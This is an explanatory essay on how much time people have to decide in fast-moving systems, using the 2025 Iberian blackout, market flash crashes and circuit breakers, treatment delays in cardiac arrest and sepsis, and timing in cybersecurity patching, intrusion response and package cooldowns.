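On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal went from acceptable voltages to a total blackout in 84 seconds. In August 2012, a faulty trading program ran for about 45 minutes and cost its owner more than $460 million. Modern grids and stock exchanges cannot run without devices that act faster than people, but people choose the settings of those devices long in advance. In markets, people also choose the rules that make speed profitable.

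### The layers of grid control

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage steady. Frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe, falls across the whole network when customers use more power than the plants produce. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure in the lines, can be too high in one region and normal in another. The table gives typical times for the controls that correct both in continental Europe.

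| Layer | What it does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Disconnect a faulty line, or a plant whose voltage is out of bounds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Automatic load shedding | Cuts off some customers when the frequency drops too far | Under a second |
| Voltage regulators on large generators | Raise or lower the local voltage | Seconds or less |
| Automatic reserves | Change the output of plants to restore the frequency | 30 seconds to 5 minutes |
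| Control-room operators | Switch lines and equipment, change exports, call up plants | Minutes to half an hour |

The fast layers give the slower ones time to act, much as a reactor's automatic systems handle the first half hour. If a large plant fails, the reserves steady the frequency within about 30 seconds, and an operator can then take ten minutes to choose a replacement.

Some blackouts develop slowly enough for operators to stop them. In the North American blackout of August 2003, about an hour passed between the loss of the first major line in Ohio and the start of the uncontrolled collapse. The joint US and Canadian investigation concluded that operators could have prevented the collapse by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. They did not know they needed to, because a software fault had silenced their alarms. Other failures leave operators much less time. In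 the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a major line, and overloads began to grow a couple of minutes later, after an unexpected fall in generation, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators.

### Spain's half hour of warning

The Iberian blackout was a voltage failure. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the network and equipment such as coils without doing useful work. A device that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so the device has to be close to where the voltage needs lowering. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less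 power flows.

Starting at 12:03, voltage and frequency in Spain swung up and down about every 1.6 seconds for almost five minutes. The Spanish grid operator later traced the swings to a solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west. A slower swing, in which generators in Spain and Portugal moved against those in eastern Europe, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes.

Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator's own account, reports that the control room followed a protocol agreed in advance. Operators reconnected high-voltage lines to strengthen the network and cut exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 megawatts in two steps. Because the swings had pulled voltages down, they also disconnected several shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

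These steps stopped the swings, but they all tended to raise the voltage, which began to climb at 12:22. Operators reconnected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28 and looked for a gas plant in the south that could help control the voltage. The fastest one needed an hour and a half to start, so they scheduled it for 14:00. At 12:30 every voltage on the transmission network was still within Spanish limits.

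### The last 84 seconds

ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's summary of it, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points, while large renewable plants begin to reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
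| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, which removes 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect within about a second, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
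| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. It rose further because the lines they had been feeding now carried less power. Relays at other plants then detected excessive voltage and disconnected those plants too.

The automatic defences also worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. Load shedding, which is meant for a shortage of generation, cut off customers as the frequency fell. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage again. The investigators found that the blackout would have happened even without the load shedding.

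### Where a human decision could have helped

The operators had about 78 seconds between the first steady rise in voltage and the point where it passed the level that even correctly set plants had to withstand. They could have helped lower the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. But operators had to decide on each reactor and switch it by hand. A few minutes earlier, they had reconnected five in about two minutes. At that pace, they might have added three more in 78 seconds if they had started at once, but the first part of the rise probably looked like the fluctuations they had been dealing with all morning.

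This is a good case for a narrow automatic device. About half of the reactors in France can switch themselves on when the voltage rises quickly. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, when 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid held. The ENTSO-E panel now recommends automatic control of reactors. Engineers still have to choose the devices' size and location carefully, because badly coordinated ones could switch too often or push the voltage too far the other way.

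The preceding half hour is harder to judge. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. The software that warns control rooms about the effects of such changes typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators who act faster than that may be relying on an outdated analysis. EPRI describes this as a trade-off between speed and security. The Spanish operators faced a trap similar to that of the crews at Kegworth and Taipei, except that they were carrying out an approved procedure for a real problem.

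They might also have called for a gas plant sooner. The plant needed 90 minutes to start, so they would have had to order it by 11:02 to have it running by 12:32. Whether they had reason to is disputed. Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing significant happened before noon and that there were no signs of what was coming. EPRI points to voltages in the emergency range and repeated swings during the morning, including an overvoltage at about 10:30 that disconnected some customers. If that was enough warning, the operators had about half an hour to decide, which is comfortable by the standards of a nuclear control room. EPRI also asks why they did not call on hydroelectric plants, which usually start much faster.

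Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct, so both accounts should be read with some caution. After the final report came out, Red Eléctrica declared that it "did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the large generating companies.

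The clearest opportunities came earlier still. One plant that could control voltage became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. Other causes were years old:

- Spanish rules made renewable plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When they cut production at 12:32, they also absorbed less.
- Some conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage supplied less than 75% of what the grid operator asked for, and faced no penalty. pv magazine adds that operators had no live display of the shortfall.
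- Spain let its main network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some plants had to stay connected only up to 435, which left no safety margin at all.
- Some plants had relays set to disconnect below the required level, and some of these acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

A fast relay set to trip too early can also shorten the time people have to act. At one substation, the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. At that rate, it would have taken about another 27 seconds to reach 435 kilovolts. Operators lost those seconds because plants disconnected too early, though an operator could have done little in that time.

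Portugal, which has similar weather and plenty of wind and solar power, already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse reached it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's grid operator had asked for a similar rule and was still waiting for regulatory approval. That approval was probably the decision that would have mattered most, and it came too late even though it was not urgent. By May 2026, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026), plants with a capacity of 14.5 gigawatts were offering voltage control on instruction, including 6 gigawatts of renewables.

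### The flash crash and a five-second pause

The speed of a voltage collapse depends on physics, but a market falls through orders that people and their programs send, and an exchange can stop accepting those orders.

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

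The program started at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had dropped by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the original program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The selling alone therefore does not explain the crash. Buyers must also have been scarce, and the pause seems to have given them time to return.

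Five seconds is too short for a trader to investigate anything. The pause probably worked because it interrupted a loop of programs reacting to each other's sales, and because new buy orders could collect while trading was stopped. One event can't prove this, since prices might have turned at that moment anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if real news caused a fall.

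Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Trading firms had built stops into their own systems so that staff could check what was happening before resuming. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this had made matters worse. A pause for human review can therefore do harm if some traders pause and others do not.

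The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015, US authorities charged a trader working from his home near London with contributing to it by placing large orders he never meant to carry out. He pleaded guilty the following year. But the sequence of events around the pause is the same regardless of who started the fall.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, had more time to react than the traders of 2010 but still lost more than $460 million. A 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened.

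In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that program on. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server received the signal and began sending orders without counting how many had already been filled.

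| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | Knight's system sends staff 97 automatic emails that mention an error connected with the old program; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the faulty server starts sending orders |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while trading continues; they remove the new software from the seven correct servers, which makes these run the old program too |
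| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders, after more than 4 million trades in 154 shares |

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the system from the market during a fault, so its engineers had to look for the cause while the losses grew. They misdiagnosed the problem, and their attempted repair multiplied the damage. If the loss had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have been about $10 million a minute, and stopping after 5 minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million.

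An automatic limit could have stopped the orders far sooner. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unintended purchases and sales. At the average rate, the total would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

But the first warnings came almost an hour and a half before the market opened. They were ordinary emails that Knight had not designed as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. As at Milford Haven, people had enough time to act until shortly before the disaster, but they did not use it because the warnings were badly designed.

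### How long do circuit breakers last?

A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. A month after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. From 2013, a system of price bands replaced this rule. The main US rules now work as follows.

| Trigger | Halt |
|---|---|
| The price of a large company's share is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes | 5 minutes |
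| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | The rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

These halts, unlike the five-second pause, are long enough for a trader to read the news, check a position and call a client. A computer imposes the halt without human approval, then people decide whether to trade at the new price. This is the division of labour described earlier for systems with a safe state. But a halted market is only roughly safe, because investors who need cash cannot sell, and those who borrowed to buy shares may still have to pay their lenders.

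A halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The two limits were so close together that traders who saw the first one approaching hurried to sell before the second. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days. On the second day the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator then suspended the rule. To work, a halt seems to need a limit that traders seldom expect the market to reach and a large enough gap before the next one.

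### Does trading need its speed?

Investors who save for retirement do not care whether a trade takes a thousandth of a second or a tenth. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that exchanges themselves create the need for speed by processing orders one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them offers to sell at $100. News then raises the share's value to $100.10, and all five see it at the same moment. The seller tries to withdraw its offer while the other four try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles one message at a time, so the seller is too late four times out of five. Firms that make such offers protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more, and they also have a reason to spend money on becoming faster than their rivals.

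Budish, Cramton and Shim tested this with the E-mini, which trades in Chicago, and a fund called SPY, which follows the same index and trades around New York. Their prices move together over minutes but hardly do over a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second), so a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity barely changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that shortened the round trip by 3 milliseconds.

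A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so even in 2005 nobody could have taken the typical trading opportunity by hand. The decision is time-critical in that sense, but only because firms compete to be first. The company whose shares they trade and the investor who owns those shares gain nothing when the winning firm trades 3 milliseconds earlier.

The economists propose frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the matching trades at a single price. If a trader is faster than its rivals by δ and the interval lasts τ, the advantage matters only for news that arrives in the last δ of the interval, which is a share of

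δ / τ

of the time. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, that is one case in a thousand. For the rest, several firms can react before the auction, and the one that offers the best price wins.

### How much the races cost

The 2015 figures come from price differences between two markets, so they cannot show who raced and lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, published in 2022 by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, uses the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or to withdraw an offer.

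The study found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races added about 0.005% to the cost of trading, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. That is trivial for one saver, but the study estimates that the worldwide total for shares is about $5 billion a year and that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

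The worldwide figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data from one city to every other market. A more basic objection is that fast traders also bring benefits. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in 2011 that automated trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large US shares. This doesn't contradict the London results, because most of that gain could come from computers replacing people, and little from some computers being a few microseconds faster than others.

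Batch auctions might not survive competition between exchanges. If only one exchange adopted them, prices elsewhere could change while its traders waited for the next auction, and some might leave. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to make speed matter less. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years before changing to continuous trading in March 2020. Some exchanges have tried the milder remedy of delaying orders. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain prices before a faster trader can exploit them.

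None of these designs would give a person time to approve a trade. Auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast, and people could not keep up with the volume even if each auction lasted a minute. But batch auctions would remove most of the reward for being faster than other firms' computers. A firm could then run an order through an extra automatic check, such as the limit that Knight had failed to connect, without losing the trade to a rival that skipped the check.

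### AI in trading

Most of the programs in these episodes followed fixed rules. In its April 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might change if firms gave more of these decisions to AI. It warned that firms using similar models or data could end up with similar holdings and sell them at the same time. A model might also learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely. The committee presented these as risks to watch and did not report that either had happened.

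British financial firms still appeared cautious about letting AI act alone in 2024. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that year, they described only 2% of their AI uses as making decisions fully autonomously. That figure covers many kinds of use, from fraud checks to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading, where much simpler programs have acted without human approval for decades.

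If the committee's first concern is right, circuit breakers may become more important and also harder to use well. A halt gives traders five or fifteen minutes to decide whether a fall makes sense. If a program follows a rule like "sell 9% of the volume", someone who knows the rule can quickly work out why it is selling. A trader may need much longer to find out why an AI model is selling, and exchanges chose the current halt lengths before that was a common problem.

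## What does delay cost in medicine and computer security?

A power grid can often tolerate a delay until the voltage passes a limit, and then the whole network may fail. In medicine the harm from waiting tends to build up more gradually, so researchers can estimate how much a patient loses with each extra minute or hour. The loss varies enormously between conditions. One minute without treatment in a cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival about as much as an eight-hour delay in treating sepsis. The estimates for computer security are rougher, but some security decisions also have to be made within a minute, while others turn out better after a wait of several days.

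### Cardiac arrest and the defibrillator button

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The cause is often a chaotic rhythm, which a defibrillator can end with an electric shock. Chest compressions keep some blood moving but are unlikely to restore a normal rhythm. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a review of devices for hospitals, calls the time to the shock the "single most important determinant of survival".

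In 1993 Mary Larsen and colleagues published a simple model based on patients in King County, Washington. With all times counted in minutes from the collapse, and the results in percentage points, it gives

survival = 67 − 2.3 × (time to compressions) − 1.1 × (time to shock) − 2.1 × (time to advanced care)

If a bystander starts compressions 2 minutes after a cardiac arrest and gives a shock after 6, and an ambulance crew takes over after 10, the three delays lower the chance of survival from 67% by 4.6, 6.6 and 21 percentage points, to about 35%. If nobody does anything, the chance falls by 5.5 points a minute and is almost zero after 12 minutes. Assuming a constant rate of decline is a simplification and the data are old, but a patient clearly can't wait for a doctor to arrive and read the heart rhythm.

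Public defibrillators therefore diagnose the heart rhythm themselves and allow a shock only if it might correct that rhythm. The review distinguishes "automated" devices, which advise a shock and wait for a person to press a button, from "automatic" devices, which deliver the shock on their own. The button press is a form of prior approval. Automatic devices tell people to stand clear before the shock, which is closer to a timed veto.

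The person who presses a defibrillator's shock button has to make sure nobody is touching the patient. They can't check the diagnosis and don't need to. If they take 5 seconds before pressing the button, the patient's chance of survival falls by less than half a percentage point, even at the full rate of 5.5 points a minute. The greater danger is that a frightened bystander never presses it. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* compared devices with and without a shock button and found that 226 of 236 untrained people delivered a shock without any instruction. The other ten may have had trouble with something else, such as attaching the pads, which an automatic shock would not solve. A 15-minute lesson made users of both kinds of device faster. The case for removing the button is stronger when the patient is already connected to the device and may be alone, as in a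 hospital bed at night.

Even implanted defibrillators, which act without anyone pressing a button, can act too soon. In a 2012 trial with 1,500 patients, Arthur Moss and colleagues set some devices to wait 60 seconds, instead of 2.5 seconds, before treating a moderately fast heart rhythm. Those devices also waited longer before treating some faster rhythms. The longer waits reduced the number of patients who received an unnecessary treatment by about three quarters. Fewer patients in that group also died, though that difference could have been chance.

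### What an hour costs in sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international treatment guideline, estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but it is hard to recognise because its signs, such as fever, confusion and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

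In 2013 New York began requiring hospitals to follow protocols for recognising and treating sepsis early. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used the records that hospitals then had to send to the state to study more than 49,000 patients from April 2014 to June 2016. Staff had started a protocol within six hours of each patient's arrival and completed a set of early steps, including blood cultures and antibiotics.

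Each extra hour before staff completed these steps was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital (margin of error 2% to 5%). NEJM Journal Watch reports the same 4% for antibiotics alone, which half the patients had received within 57 minutes. A delay in giving fluids made no measurable difference, but Choe cautions in *Does early identification and treatment of sepsis using protocols improve outcomes?* that this result was the most open to distortion by other differences between patients.

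A 4% rise in the odds of death is a small rise in risk for one patient. A patient with a 20% chance of dying has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. After an hour's delay the odds are 0.26, which is a 20.6% chance. Delaying treatment by an hour for 160 such patients would lead to about one extra death. Such deaths add up to a serious loss across a whole state, but there is still time for a doctor to review each case. If a computer flags a possible case and a doctor takes 10 minutes to check it, the patient's risk rises by about 0.1 percentage points.

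Delay may do much more harm in septic shock, when sepsis makes blood pressure dangerously low. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* cites a 2006 study in which each untreated hour of shock raised mortality by 7.6%. Some later studies could not confirm that figure, and several found no link between delayed antibiotics and death.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because researchers have to observe delays instead of assigning them at random. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* studied 1,559 patients in Norway and found that 13.6% of those who got antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who waited two to three hours. Doctors presumably treated the sickest patients first, which makes speed look harmful when it probably isn't. On the other hand, a well-run hospital may be both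 faster and better at everything else, which makes speed look more useful than it is. Seymour's team adjusted for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment removes both problems completely.

### When a deadline causes needless treatment

A deadline for antibiotics also affects patients who turn out not to have sepsis. *Sepsis*, an article comparing fixed protocols with individual treatment, reports that England's National Health Service held back 4% of each hospital's money and returned a quarter of that for each of four targets the hospital met. One target was to give antibiotics within an hour of diagnosing sepsis in the emergency department.

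An earlier version counted the hour from the patient's arrival, so doctors also had to make the diagnosis within that hour. Counting from diagnosis was an improvement, but emergency departments still used markedly more antibiotics, including powerful drugs that the same scheme was trying to restrict because bacteria become resistant to them. As with the Indiana call centres, the target rewarded a quick response whether or not it was right.

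The article also criticises SEP-1, the American reporting rule for sepsis. Staff may have to complete up to 141 tasks and spend three hours on paperwork for a single patient. The article cites a systematic review that found no good evidence that the rule improves survival.

The current international guideline sets deadlines according to how ill the patient is and how sure the doctor is. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching service for emergency doctors, summarises them as follows, counting from when the doctor recognises the problem.

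| How likely is sepsis? | With shock | Without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Probable or definite | Antibiotics within 1 hour | Antibiotics within 1 hour |
| Possible | Antibiotics within 1 hour | A short investigation, then antibiotics within 3 hours if infection still seems likely |

The guideline rates the certainty of the evidence for these deadlines as very low. The 2021 edition set the same deadlines, but the 2016 edition recommended antibiotics within an hour for every patient with sepsis. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs an intensive care unit in Minnesota, told CHEST Physician that the approach leaves doctors "some latitude to be thoughtful".

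Even a delay that does little harm is justified only if it does more good. Suppose 100 patients may have sepsis and none is in shock. Forty of them have it, and each of those has a 10% chance of dying. If each hour of delay raises their odds of death by 4%, two extra hours of tests would cause about 0.3 deaths. If the tests cleared all the other 60, doctors would avoid about 200 needless courses of antibiotics for each extra death. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless course does and whether the 4% applies to these patients. It may not, because Seymour's study also included patients in shock, for whom delay is probably more dangerous.

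### Containing an intruder

Someone who breaks into one computer on a company's network usually tries to move to others that hold more valuable data. Security companies call the time between the break-in and that move the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, measured an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

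Suppose an alarm sounds 4 minutes after a break-in and an analyst needs 15 minutes to understand it and disconnect the computer. If the intruder takes 29 minutes to move to another computer, the analyst has 10 minutes to spare, but an intruder who takes 27 seconds has moved before the alarm sounds.

A company can let software disconnect an ordinary laptop at once and have an analyst check afterwards. If the alarm was false, the employee loses some working time, and the analyst can reconnect the laptop in minutes. But disconnecting a hospital's patient records because of a false alarm could do more harm than many intruders would. A company or hospital can decide long before an attack which machines the software may disconnect by itself.

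Many criminals who break into networks pass their access to another group, which then steals data or locks the files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The groups that break in now often install their partners' tools during the break-in, so the attackers, like the designers of a reactor's shutdown system, make their decisions beforehand rather than in those 22 seconds. Kutscher advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

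But Mandiant also found that intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The 15 minutes an analyst takes hardly matter by comparison, and better detection would help far more than removing the analyst. The 14-day figure probably overstates how slow defenders are, since a company that stops an intruder within minutes has little reason to call in Mandiant. CrowdStrike sells software that responds automatically, so it has an interest in showing that attackers are fast.

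### Patching a known flaw

A patch is an update that corrects a flaw in a program. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so once a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, collects Mandiant's estimates of the average time between a patch and the first known attack.

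| Year | Average days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

A negative number means that attacks began before the patch existed. Faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks, but it still protects everyone the attackers have not yet reached. The averages include only exploited flaws, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower them substantially.

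Another security company, Rapid7, measures the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws under attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

Rapid7 attributes the acceleration to AI and automation, but there is little evidence for AI's share. In Mandiant's series, 58 days of the 70-day drop had occurred by 2023, when language models were still poor at this kind of work. Kutscher reports that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their attacks in 2025, but says most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. AI models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so their share is probably larger now than the 2025 figures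 suggest.

Defenders are much slower. According to the same website, serious flaws in web applications take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix, with little improvement. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt corrected versions of the outside code they relied on. Some projects used Dependabot, a GitHub tool that detects new versions and proposes updates, either for security fixes only or for every new version.

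| Use of Dependabot | Median days to adopt the corrected version |
|---|---|
| None | 110.6 |
| Security fixes | 73.2 |
| All new versions | 10.4 |

The projects that use the tool may also be better maintained in other ways, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. But they didn't have to give up human approval to achieve the 100-day gap. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite a finding that outside tools automatically accepted only about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. When a patch waits for 110 days, probably nobody noticed it or made time for it, and the half hour a reviewer needs is rarely the reason.

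### An update for every machine at once

CrowdStrike's software caused one of the largest computer failures in history. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' Windows computers an update that specified which suspicious behaviour the software should look for. The update relied on 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

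CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent smaller updates to everyone at once to keep up with new attacks. An automatic check should have caught the mistake in the faulty update, but the check was also faulty. CrowdStrike said the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so it is hard to see what harm a delay of a few hours would have done.

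The company then adopted staged release for these updates too. They now go to a small group of machines first and spread further only if those keep working. Customers also have more control over when they receive them. Suppose the first group had been 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had waited an hour before continuing. About 85,000 computers would have failed, and the other 99% would have waited an extra hour. Because the crashes happened almost at once, even a 15-minute wait might have been enough. During a real attack, a company could shorten the stages without skipping them. Staged release doesn't require a person to approve each step, since software can stop the release when crash reports rise.

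### Waiting before installing new packages

Most programs include packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm. If an attacker steals the password of someone who maintains a popular package, they can publish a malicious version, and automatic tools may install it within minutes. In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

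One defence against malicious package updates is a cooldown, a waiting period during which a tool ignores newly released versions. This gives researchers and automatic scanners time to find malicious code before most users install it. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release.

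Three counts suggest that waiting would prevent many of these attacks:

- William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had been open for less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).
- daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists 21 well-known incidents. A seven-day wait would have blocked 11, reduced the exposure in 2 and not helped in 8.
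- Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen passwords or access keys, which produced 41 malicious versions. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of these and a seven-day wait 40.

The results differ mainly because the samples differ. The list of 21 includes five incidents that did not come through a malicious package, such as the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. If those five are excluded, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of 16. Santos-Grueiro counts only the kind of attack that waiting is best at stopping.

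In Santos-Grueiro's data, the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. A three-day delay would therefore have worked as well as a seven-day one. A two-hour delay, which Microsoft's VS Code editor applies to automatic extension updates, would have missed more than half of the malicious versions.

Waiting also did better than a more elaborate check. The installation tool pnpm can refuse a version that has weaker evidence of who published it than earlier versions had, but this would have flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious versions. It also blocks a genuine security fix for semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, because a maintainer published the fix by hand. The records look the same whether a maintainer or a thief uploaded the code, so the check can alert a person but can't determine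 which of them did.

These counts include only discovered attacks. An attacker spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program, before adding a hidden way in. A week's wait would have made no difference in that case. Datadog also warns that attackers may learn to keep malicious code inactive until the waiting period is over.

Waiting to update software can be risky because old versions have known flaws. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, cite research in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security problems. They also tested two AI coding agents, which often recalled old version numbers from their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Their tool, also called YUL, corrected more than 90% of these choices by blocking outdated versions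 and directing the agent to the latest one. But the latest version may be only ten minutes old, and if it is malicious, a rule that always requires the latest version would lead the agent to it.

GitHub's Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version of a package but proposes security fixes immediately, according to *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Users can change the wait. Before the three-day wait became the default, Tanaka's team found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a waiting period, and most of them chose seven days. Many did so after a warning from a program that checks their settings. One such program, zizmor, recommends at least seven days by default, so projects may have chosen that number more because of the tool than because of any calculation.

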